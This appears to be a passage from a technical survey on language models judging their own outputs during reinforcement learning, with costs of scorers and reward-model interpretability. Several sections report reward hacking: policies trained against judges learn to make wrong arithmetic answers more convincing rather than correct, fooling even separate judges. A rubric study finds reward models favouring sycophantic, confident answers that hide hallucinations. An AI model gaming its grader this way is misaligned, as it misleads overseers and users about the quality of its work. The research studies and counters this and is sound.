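### Live judges and frozen copies

Yuan and colleagues' loop updates the judge once per round. Other systems update it at every training step or never, and both approaches have produced good results.

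Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, train one live model as both "player" and "referee". They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. Each batch mixes three kinds of task. For maths and coding problems, a program checks the result. For annotated preference data, the policy scores several existing answers and receives a reward for putting them in the right order:

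$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the policy's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is that answer's position in the annotated ranking, with higher values for better answers. Suppose the annotators ranked A above B and B above C, and the policy scores them 8, 5 and 6. The policy orders two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the reward is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. The reward ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

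The remaining tasks are open-ended prompts. The policy writes eight answers to each, grades all eight in a single pass, and trains on those grades. Lu and colleagues leave these prompts out for the first 100 steps so that the policy learns to grade before it trains on its own grades.

They compared URPO with GRPO guided by separate reward models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval comparisons.

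| Scorer for open-ended prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Separate scalar reward model | 36.40 | 32.08 |
| Separate generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| The policy itself (URPO) | 44.84 | 35.66 |

URPO also scored higher than the generative reward model on AlpacaEval when training started from Qwen3-8B (39.25 vs. 36.77) and from a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B (41.49 vs. 36.15).

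The judge is not the only difference between URPO and the baselines, though. URPO's policy also trains on the preference data, which the baselines reserve for their reward models. A version of URPO without open-ended prompts, and so without any self-judged rewards, still averaged 35.03 on maths, so most of the maths advantage does not come from self-judging. That version scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval, which shows that the open-ended prompts help with following instructions, but it is unclear how much of URPO's 2.6-point lead on that benchmark comes from using the policy as the judge.

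The same reservation applies to the claim that URPO produces a better judge. URPO scored 85.15 on RewardBench, against 83.55 for the separate generative reward model, but the version with that score never graded its own open-ended answers. This suggests that the gain came from learning to reason and to rank in one model. Without annotated preferences, URPO scored only 62.39, compared with 57.22 for the untrained model. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards alone can't teach a base model to judge reliably.

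Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, instead freeze the judge as a copy of the starting policy, so that its feedback stays consistent. Their tasks are medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. The judge answers true or false for each criterion, and the reward depends on which criteria are met.

The method also uses white-box access to the judge. A single reward for a long answer doesn't show which parts earned it, so Zhang and colleagues calculate how sensitive the judge's verdict is to each token. For token $t$ they take the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), and multiply the two:

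$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{verdict})$$

A softmax turns these values into positive shares that add up to one, and each token receives its share of the reward. The shares are a first-order approximation and don't explain the verdict.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B as both policy and judge, the method scored 3.8 points higher on the medical benchmark HealthBench than RuscaRL, an earlier method that gives each answer a single reward. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, it scored 55.0 and RuscaRL scored 53.9. Qwen3-30B, a stronger model not used in training, graded the test answers. These comparisons mainly test the token-level rewards, so they don't show how a policy's own judgements compare with those of a larger judge.

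A small model can probably serve as a judge here because the rubrics already contain much of what a good answer should include, and the model only has to decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. The result is weaker evidence for self-judging when the only instruction is "score this answer from 0 to 5".

The Chinese company DeepSeek also uses self-judging in its large commercial models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, states that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy acts as a generative reward model on rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek did this when training specialist models for different domains, then distilled more than ten of them into a single model.

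According to the technical report, this arrangement scores answers robustly and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. The report's description of the method gives no measurements for either claim and doesn't compare the arrangement with a separate judge. There is generally little public evidence on such practices, which developers often document only in part, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 shows that a major developer considers self-judging good enough to use, but provides little evidence of how it compares with the alternatives.

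### When acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

Most of these results come from open-ended tasks, where another language model gives the final score. On arithmetic problems, a program can check whether answers with higher grades are more often correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this test on GSM8K.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions per round and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds and checked the final answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off. This held its accuracy near 20%, leaving many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

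On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of those the judge accepted and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The judge's verdicts, not DPO, therefore caused the inflation.

Simple algebra limits how large the gap can get. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and $t$ the share of correct answers it accepts. Then

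$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1 - a$$

With accuracy near 0.2, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed about 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% before self-judged training, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was already 89% accurate, and acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy. The failure is worst for policies that are often wrong, which are also the ones a developer most wants to improve.

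A second experiment used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Zhou ran it five times, changing only the random seed, and tested each run on 256 questions. In three runs, acceptance rose by 0.16, 0.21 and 0.16 while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Whether the failure appeared therefore depended on the seed, and a developer who ran only one could easily have missed it.

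A different judge also accepted many of the bad answers from the Gemma runs. Zhou had Qwen3-4B regrade three of the five runs. In the two inflated runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In the run without inflation, the share fell to 31%. Training in the inflated runs had made the answers more persuasive in general, not just to Gemma.

Optimising against the judge can cause the same problem without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then picked programs that the same model accepted when acting as judge. Compared with picking a program at random, this widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the success rate on hidden tests from 0.20 to 0.59, while the success rate hardly changed.

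### Making the judge answer first

Zhou argues that a judge looking at a finished answer scores how plausible it is. Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer when uncertain didn't help much. After self-judged training, a Qwen3-4B judge with that instruction still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge still saw the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing them, and accepted only if the two matched. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

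A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Under the recompute instruction, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced what it wrote.

Zhou then used the blind-solving judge as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the inflation didn't appear. This stopped the policy from getting better at persuasion, but its accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

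For the Gemma policy, the blind solver was Qwen3-4B. In the two inflated runs, it accepted at most 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 62% and 64% under direct judging. Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than independence, because the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while Zhou limited the ordinary Gemma judge to 256.

The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The final answers must also be ones that a program can match. For an essay or medical advice, the nearest equivalent might be a judge that commits to a rubric before reading the answer, which Zhou leaves for future work.

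### The same test with separate judges

If sharing weights caused the inflation, a separate frozen judge should prevent it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge read a problem and a solution and was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

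The same failure appeared. Acceptance rose in all 11 policy-judge combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 tested. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance reached about 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

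Wang also trained both policies on a reward for correct answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so the judge's reward had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it may not have learned much from any reward in such a short run.

False-positive rates rose much more for some judges than for others. Wang measured the rise by late in training as a fraction of the largest rise possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy, this fraction was 0.37 with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, 0.67 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 with OLMo-2-7B. It was generally lower for judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training (rank correlation −0.69), and within each family it was lower for the larger judge.

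Wang found evidence against some researchers' expectation that the capability gap between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own quality. The experiment compared a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge to a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first pair has the wider gap, while the second has the better judge. If the gap mattered more, the 3-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate should have taken at least as long to get halfway to its maximum, but it got there about 3.5 times sooner.

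If the outcome depended on the gap between judge and policy, self-judging would always be a poor choice, because a policy judging itself has almost no gap. If it depends on the judge's quality instead, a strong policy could be an acceptable judge of its own work. Wang's evidence leans towards judge quality, but 12 combinations are too few to tell the two explanations apart statistically. Only one combination used a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

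### Self-preference and correlated errors

Sharing weights between the policy and the judge could still make grading worse through self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. One plausible cause is that a model assigns high probability to its own phrasing and gives higher scores to more probable text.

Much of this bias would cancel in the loops described above. Both answers in a preference pair usually come from the same policy, and GRPO compares each answer with others from that policy. Adding the same bonus to everything the policy writes doesn't affect these comparisons, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't affect the DPO loss. The bias could matter when answers from different models are compared. This happens to some extent in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the current policy grades answers from earlier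 and later versions.

Zhou's figures allow a rough check for self-preference. Before self-judged training, Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, while Qwen accepted 65% of its own. On Gemma's wrong answers, the rates were 54% for Gemma and 35% for Qwen. Gemma was more lenient on both sets, by 11 points on Qwen's answers and by about 20 on its own. The larger gap on its own answers fits a mild self-preference, but the evidence is weak because the two sets differ in size and content.

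Correlated errors are a more serious concern, since they don't cancel. If a policy and its judge have learned the same wrong rule for percentages, the judge may accept the answers that follow the rule and reject the correct ones. Training would then reinforce the mistake. The question is how much less often a separate judge shares the policy's errors. Zhou had several judges grade wrong answers from the Qwen3-4B policy before and after self-judged training:

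| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

The rate rose for every judge, so having different weights from the policy didn't fully protect any of them. It rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, which suggests that related models share more of the policy's blind spots. However, Gemma's rate started so high that it had less room to rise.

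Combining judges was of limited help. The Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training, about 17% more than if their errors had been independent. When Zhou trained a policy to satisfy all three judges, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Wang found less overlap. Llama-3.2-3B accepted few of the answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had wrongly accepted, but more of those that larger Qwen judges had wrongly accepted. A second judge can therefore catch some of these errors, but a developer can't count on it.

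The closest thing to a direct test of shared weights is Zhou's run training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 0.40, compared with about 0.61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself. Part of that reduction may come from Llama being stricter to begin with, and even if none of it does, about two thirds of the gap remains.

Judging without a reference answer is therefore the main cause of the inflation. The inflation also occurs with separate judges, and it nearly disappears when the same model has to produce its own answer first. It does not depend on the judge changing along with the policy. When Zhou kept the original Qwen3-4B judge fixed, it accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 65% before training, so a frozen copy would not have prevented the failure.

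Shared weights probably account for a smaller part, because closely related models overlap more in their errors. They also tie the judge's quality to the policy's. A developer with a separate judge can choose one that is better at recognising wrong answers. In Wang's experiments, a better judge accepted about half of a policy's wrong answers by the end of training, while a worse one accepted nearly all of them.

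## What a separate scorer costs

Using a separate scorer means annotating examples, training the scorer on them, holding its weights in memory, scoring each answer, and retraining it as the policy changes. Self-judging reduces or removes most of these requirements, but each score usually takes more compute. Since a long training run may need millions of scores, the extra compute can outweigh what self-judging saves.

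| Cost | Separate trained scorer | Separate prompted judge | Policy as its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Labels for training and checking | Labels for checking | Labels for checking |
| Training | One extra model | None | None beyond the policy's own |
| Memory | A second set of weights, often small | A second set, often large, or API fees | None, or a frozen copy of the policy |
| Scoring an answer | One reading by a small model | A reading and usually a written verdict | A reading and usually a written verdict by the full-size policy |
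| Retraining | New labels and more training | None | Happens as the policy trains, if the judge is live |

The last column describes self-judging in its simplest form. Yuan and colleagues and the URPO team both used annotated data to teach their policies to grade, so they still needed labels but not a second model.

### Annotation

The cost of a label depends mostly on how long a person needs to make a judgement. Each comparison used to train Christiano and colleagues' backflip took less than four seconds on average. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and applications to carry out an instruction. Three people independently judged each recording, which could run to 100 steps, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work averaged about 47 minutes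 per recording. At that rate, 100,000 recordings would take nearly 80,000 hours.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how far a training run can reduce its use of expert judgement, with a stronger language model standing in for the human expert. In one setting, the policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave each story written feedback and a score out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points but took roughly 150,000 graded stories. Ye and Benton then tried to recover this gain with less expert feedback, using graders built from Qwen3-8B itself. In most versions, they paused training at intervals to collect expert feedback on the policy's latest stories and update the grader.

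| Grader used in training | Stories graded by the expert | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | About 150,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B with the expert's grading instructions | Only those needed to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B with rubrics based on expert feedback | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on expert feedback, smallest version | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | About 80% |
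| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on expert feedback, largest version | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |

The 8% result is for a policy graded by a copy of its starting model without the expert's feedback. The same arrangement recovered 39% of the gain in a second setting, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Rubrics brought no improvement there, but fine-tuning the grader recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert samples. Haiku is the stronger model, but the tasks also differed, so the two settings don't show how much a policy's ability reduces the need for labels.

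Writing a rubric took feedback on only ten stories. Most of the 3,000 samples were used to choose between candidate rubrics and to check whether the expert's score had started to fall. A self-judge that needs no training labels can therefore still need many labels for monitoring.

Written feedback also made each label more useful. Ye and Benton trained a scalar reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. In every round, the expert's score began to fall within 200 steps of training against this reward model. Graders that learned from the written feedback could be trained against for much longer without this decline, even when they never saw the expert's scores. Each method had only one or two runs, and a human expert's comments may be less consistent than a model's.

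### Training the scorer and computing a score

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Ignoring the extra work that attention requires on long texts, this gives

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Suppose a prompt and its answer together contain 1,500 tokens. A scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters reads them once, using about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ operations. A policy with 70 billion parameters that reads the same text and writes a 500-token verdict uses about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, or 13 times as many. The policy's size accounts for a factor of ten, and writing the verdict adds a third to that. If the policy also had 7 billion parameters, judging its own answer would use only a third more operations than the scalar reward model.

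A live policy can avoid some of this computation if the grading instructions come straight after the answer, because it can reuse stored intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Writing the verdict then takes $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, a little over three times the scalar model's total. An implicit reward needs no verdict. The policy already computes its own probabilities as it generates the answer, so only the reference model has to process the answer separately. This takes $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations if the reference model has 70 billion parameters.

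Training the 7-billion-parameter scorer adds little computation. It takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, because the model also has to compute gradients. One pass over 100,000 preference pairs, with 1,500 tokens for each prompt and answer, takes about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The scorer uses $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ fewer operations per answer than the 70-billion-parameter self-judge without reuse, so it saves as many operations as its training took after about 49,000 answers.

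A run with 1,000 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, needs about 8.2 million scores. Even retraining the scorer ten times on equally large datasets would use only about 6% of the operations saved. Labels are therefore usually the main upfront cost of a trained scorer, and retraining is expensive mainly because it needs new ones.

#### Memory

At two bytes per parameter, the scorer's weights take up 14 gigabytes and the policy's take up 140. Training the policy takes far more memory, because the computer also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for the policy. A small frozen scorer adds about 1% to this.

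Self-judging therefore saves little memory compared with using a small scorer. It saves more compared with using a separate 70-billion-parameter judge, which would add 140 gigabytes. A frozen copy of the policy would take the same space, but the training setup may already hold a copy of the starting model as the reference for the KL penalty. A judge that is also a copy of the starting model, as in *Grad2Reward*, could share those weights.

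#### Reading and writing

A written verdict takes longer to produce than you would expect from the number of operations, because a language model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. It can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to run again for each token it generates, because each one depends on those before it. Every run has to move all of the model's weights from memory to the processor.

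Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can move about 3 terabytes per second from memory and perform up to about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Four of them can hold the 70-billion-parameter policy. At full speed, they would process the 1,500 tokens in about 0.05 seconds. Generating each new token requires moving all 140 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 0.012 seconds, so generating 500 tokens takes about 6 seconds.

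GPUs can generate many verdicts in parallel, sharing each transfer of the weights among them. This greatly reduces the GPU time needed per verdict, but individual verdicts don't arrive any sooner, and a training step may have to wait for the slowest one.

A language model can judge an answer without writing out a verdict. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) made an early case for using such a judge in place of a trained scorer. Its standard method used a language model to label preference pairs, then trained a reward model on the labels. In a variant called direct RLAIF, the language model instead rated each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the probability of each number. The paper reported better results with the direct method, which removes the labelling and reward-model training stages. The direct method also avoids the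 slow step of writing a verdict, because the score comes from the probabilities of a single token. A large judge still has to read every answer, however, so the method uses more compute per answer than a small trained scorer.

### What scores cost on the market

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the price of getting a written verdict from a model with the price of getting only a probability. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the verdicts, prompted to find the earliest mistake in an attempt at a task. The probabilities came from Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Fan and colleagues used Jev as supplied, without training it on labels for the task. Its size and training data are not public.

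The test items came from four collections of reasoning problems and agent tasks that contain mistakes. The ranges below show how the averages varied between collections. The bottom two rows scale the measurements to the run of 8.2 million scores.

| | Prompted judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 items | $10.7–27.2 | $0.06–0.73 |
| Median time per item | 7.3–10.3 seconds | 0.25–0.32 seconds |
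| Price of 8.2 million items | About $88,000–223,000 | About $500–6,000 |
| Time for 8.2 million items, 1,000 at a time | 17–23 hours | 34–44 minutes |

Each item was a whole task with all its steps, so scoring short chat answers could cost less. The two models also did different work, since the judge named one step while the decision model scored every step. Fan and colleagues compare the models on price and speed but not on accuracy, so the figures don't show whether the more expensive model is more accurate. API prices also include the seller's margin, so they don't directly measure computation.

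The comparison is evidence that short numerical outputs can be cheap. It doesn't show that a developer must train a scorer to get them, because Jev 1.13 is not a reward model that a developer trained on its own annotations.

Fan and colleagues used the decision model to score the individual steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy as it trained in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and added these scores to the usual reward for completing the task. Scoring nearly half a million steps cost about $19 in fees and took less than 2% of the training time. The policy completed 90% of test tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66% for a policy trained with GRPO on the task outcome alone.

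The runs with step scores also finished 4 to 10 hours sooner, because the agents learned to complete tasks in fewer steps. A scorer can therefore reduce the total time a run takes if its feedback makes the policy learn faster. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the policy's own judgements would have had the same effect.

### When a cheap judge isn't good enough

Sun and colleagues built OSReward to test whether judges can tell if a computer-use agent completed its task. They gave 27 models the agent's last five screenshots and a written record of its actions and reasoning, then compared the models' verdicts with human labels. The full set has 1,019 recordings, and a hard subset has 284, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on.

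On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time and cost about $100 per pass. A judge costing about 42 times less was only about 3 points less accurate. The gap was much larger on the hard subset, where Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, GPT-5.5 scored 67.3% at $45 per pass, and the best judge costing less than $3 scored 57.0%.

Other ways of improving the verdict didn't help much. A majority vote of the top three judges cost several times as much as the best single judge but was only about one point more accurate, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same recordings. More reasoning helped weak judges by a few points but barely changed the strongest ones.

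Sun and colleagues responded by training their own scorers, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, and releasing the weights and data. To avoid paying for human labels, they collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judge models on a separate set of recordings and kept only the recordings on which the judges almost all agreed. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on about 96,600 examples of the judges' reasoning and verdicts. They then ran a round of reinforcement learning that targeted false successes, cases in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't.

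| Judge | Price per pass over the full set | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About $100 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Under $3 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | – | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
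| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | – | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

Ordinary accuracy is misleading on the hard set because about 70% of its recordings are failures. A judge that rejected every recording would match Opus 4.8's accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects.

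On that measure, training improved the 9-billion-parameter model by 6 points rather than 21, and Gemini 3 Flash still did better than either OS-Shepherd model. Much of the gain in ordinary accuracy came from the model becoming stricter. It caught four times as many hard failures as before, but the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. That may still be a good trade-off for reinforcement learning, because scoring a failure as a success rewards the policy for work it didn't do.

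The price difference adds up during training. For a modest run of 200 updates, with 16 answers to each of 16 tasks, Sun and colleagues estimate that scoring would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Opus 4.8. Their figure of $100 per pass, however, would put Opus 4.8 closer to $5,000. The $68 is what an API might charge; a laboratory that runs the model itself pays for GPU time instead.

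Such a run needs 51,200 verdicts, and labelling the training data took 321,631. If each of those cost as much as a verdict from the judge that OS-Shepherd replaces, the labels would pay for themselves after six or seven runs, not counting the cost of training the scorer. A single run of 8.2 million scores would repay them many times over.

### Calling the costly judge only when needed

A developer can also let a cheap scorer handle most answers and send only the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. If a share $p$ of answers goes to the judge, the average cost per answer is

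$$c = c_{\text{cheap}} + p\, c_{\text{judge}}$$

With the 7-billion-parameter scorer and a judge that uses as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter policy, sending 10% of answers to the judge takes about $4.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per answer, less than a fifth of the compute needed to judge them all. Sending 40% takes nearly half. The judge accounts for most of the compute once $p$ exceeds 7.5%, so the saving depends mainly on how rarely the system calls it.

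Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small errors in well-styled answers, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. A strong scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

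The difficulty is deciding when the cheap scorer is unsure. Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a scalar reward is poorly defined. Only score differences matter, so two scorers could disagree about the numbers and agree about every comparison. They therefore trained a pairwise model, which reads two answers together and estimates the difference in reward between them:

$$p(x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

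Here $g$ is the model's raw estimate of the difference, $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the model's hidden representation of the pair, $\Sigma$ is a matrix that summarises the training pairs, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. As the pair becomes less like the training data, $u$ grows. The system calls the judge when $u$ exceeds a threshold.

Two similar answers of about the same quality would have a small $g$. If the training data contained many such pairs, $u$ would also be small, and the system would not call the judge. Xu and colleagues reason that the judge can't add much in this case, because people would disagree about the pair too. The judge is more useful when the scorer lacks relevant training data.

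Methods such as GRPO can use these comparisons without individual scores, but comparing every pair takes more computation. For 16 answers, a scalar reward model runs 16 times, while a pairwise model runs 120 times and processes two answers each time.

In the experiments, the scorer was less accurate on pairs with higher $u$, as intended. Sending these pairs to the judge gave higher accuracy on reward-model benchmarks than sending it the same number of random pairs, and produced better policies. However, a high threshold can still leave many of the scorer's mistakes uncorrected.

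Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, avoid a second model by using one 14-billion-parameter reward model for both stages. It first picks answer A or answer B with a single token. If it isn't confident enough, it writes out its reasoning and gives a final verdict. The confidence is

$$c(x) = \left| \log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} \right|$$

where $P(\text{A})$ and $P(\text{B})$ are the probabilities of the two verdict tokens. The default threshold is 5, so the model stops after one token only if it considers one verdict at least 148 times as likely as the other. To keep the reasoning from simply repeating the first choice, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on each pair twice, once after forcing it to start with A and once with B, and rewarded only a correct final verdict.

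Averaged over three benchmarks, the model scored 76.8% with single-token verdicts and 82.9% when it always reasoned. Reasoning only when unsure gave 81.1%, about 70% of the possible improvement. On RM-Bench, Zhu and colleagues also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | Share of cases with written reasoning | Average tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 219 | 81.3% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 505 | 84.9% |
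| 7 | 76.1% | 784 | 87.2% |

The main results give 81.9% at a threshold of 5, so these figures are more useful for comparing thresholds than for judging absolute accuracy. Cutting the writing from 784 tokens to 219 lowers accuracy by about 6 points here. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, raising the threshold from 3 to 7 increased the writing from 610 tokens to 1,459 but improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold using labelled examples from the intended task.

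Both systems miss errors that the low-compute scorer makes confidently. On RM-Bench, 12.5% of CAMEL's confident single-token verdicts were wrong. Written reasoning would have corrected 44% of those mistakes, but the threshold prevented the model from using it.

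## Looking inside a reward model

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) identify another drawback of training a policy with DPO, the loss of an "explicit, inspectable RM". But Sodhi and colleagues regard trained reward models as black boxes, unlike judges with written rubrics.

The two positions are compatible, because a separate reward model is easy to experiment on even though its scores come without reasons. The practical issue is how much such experiments reveal.

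### Rewriting a reward model as a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues developed ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for a rubric that makes a judge prefer the same answers as a trained reward model. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed while the rubric changes. For prompts $x$ and pairs of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

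where each $P$ is the probability of preferring $y_1$. If the reward model's probability is 0.8, a judge at 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.09 and a judge at 0.3 incurs a loss of 0.53. Disagreements about near-ties cost very little.

ARGO uses reinforcement learning to find the rubric, repeating four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, usually with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
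2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs. The rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring rubrics more probable.
4. ARGO rewrites the language model's prompt to include feedback on what worked in the last round.

The researchers applied this to two reward models. One learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. A leading rubric for the ordinary users' model ranked relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy. It described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to favour a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise, and to penalise refusals to guess. Sodhi and colleagues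 warn that training on these preferences could make a policy sycophantic and hide its hallucinations.

The experts' rubric put more weight on following instructions exactly. It penalised invented details, long lists of options and claims to have done something the model can't do, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences don't explain all of the difference.

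The result for a third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages look, is easier to check. ARGO's rubric for this model put layout and typography above working functions. In one example, the model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken.

For the ordinary users' model, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, while rubrics trained on the users' original labels were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. Their post doesn't make clear which labels they used to calculate the 64% figure. If they used the users' labels, some of the difference comes from noise in those labels rather than from worse rubrics.

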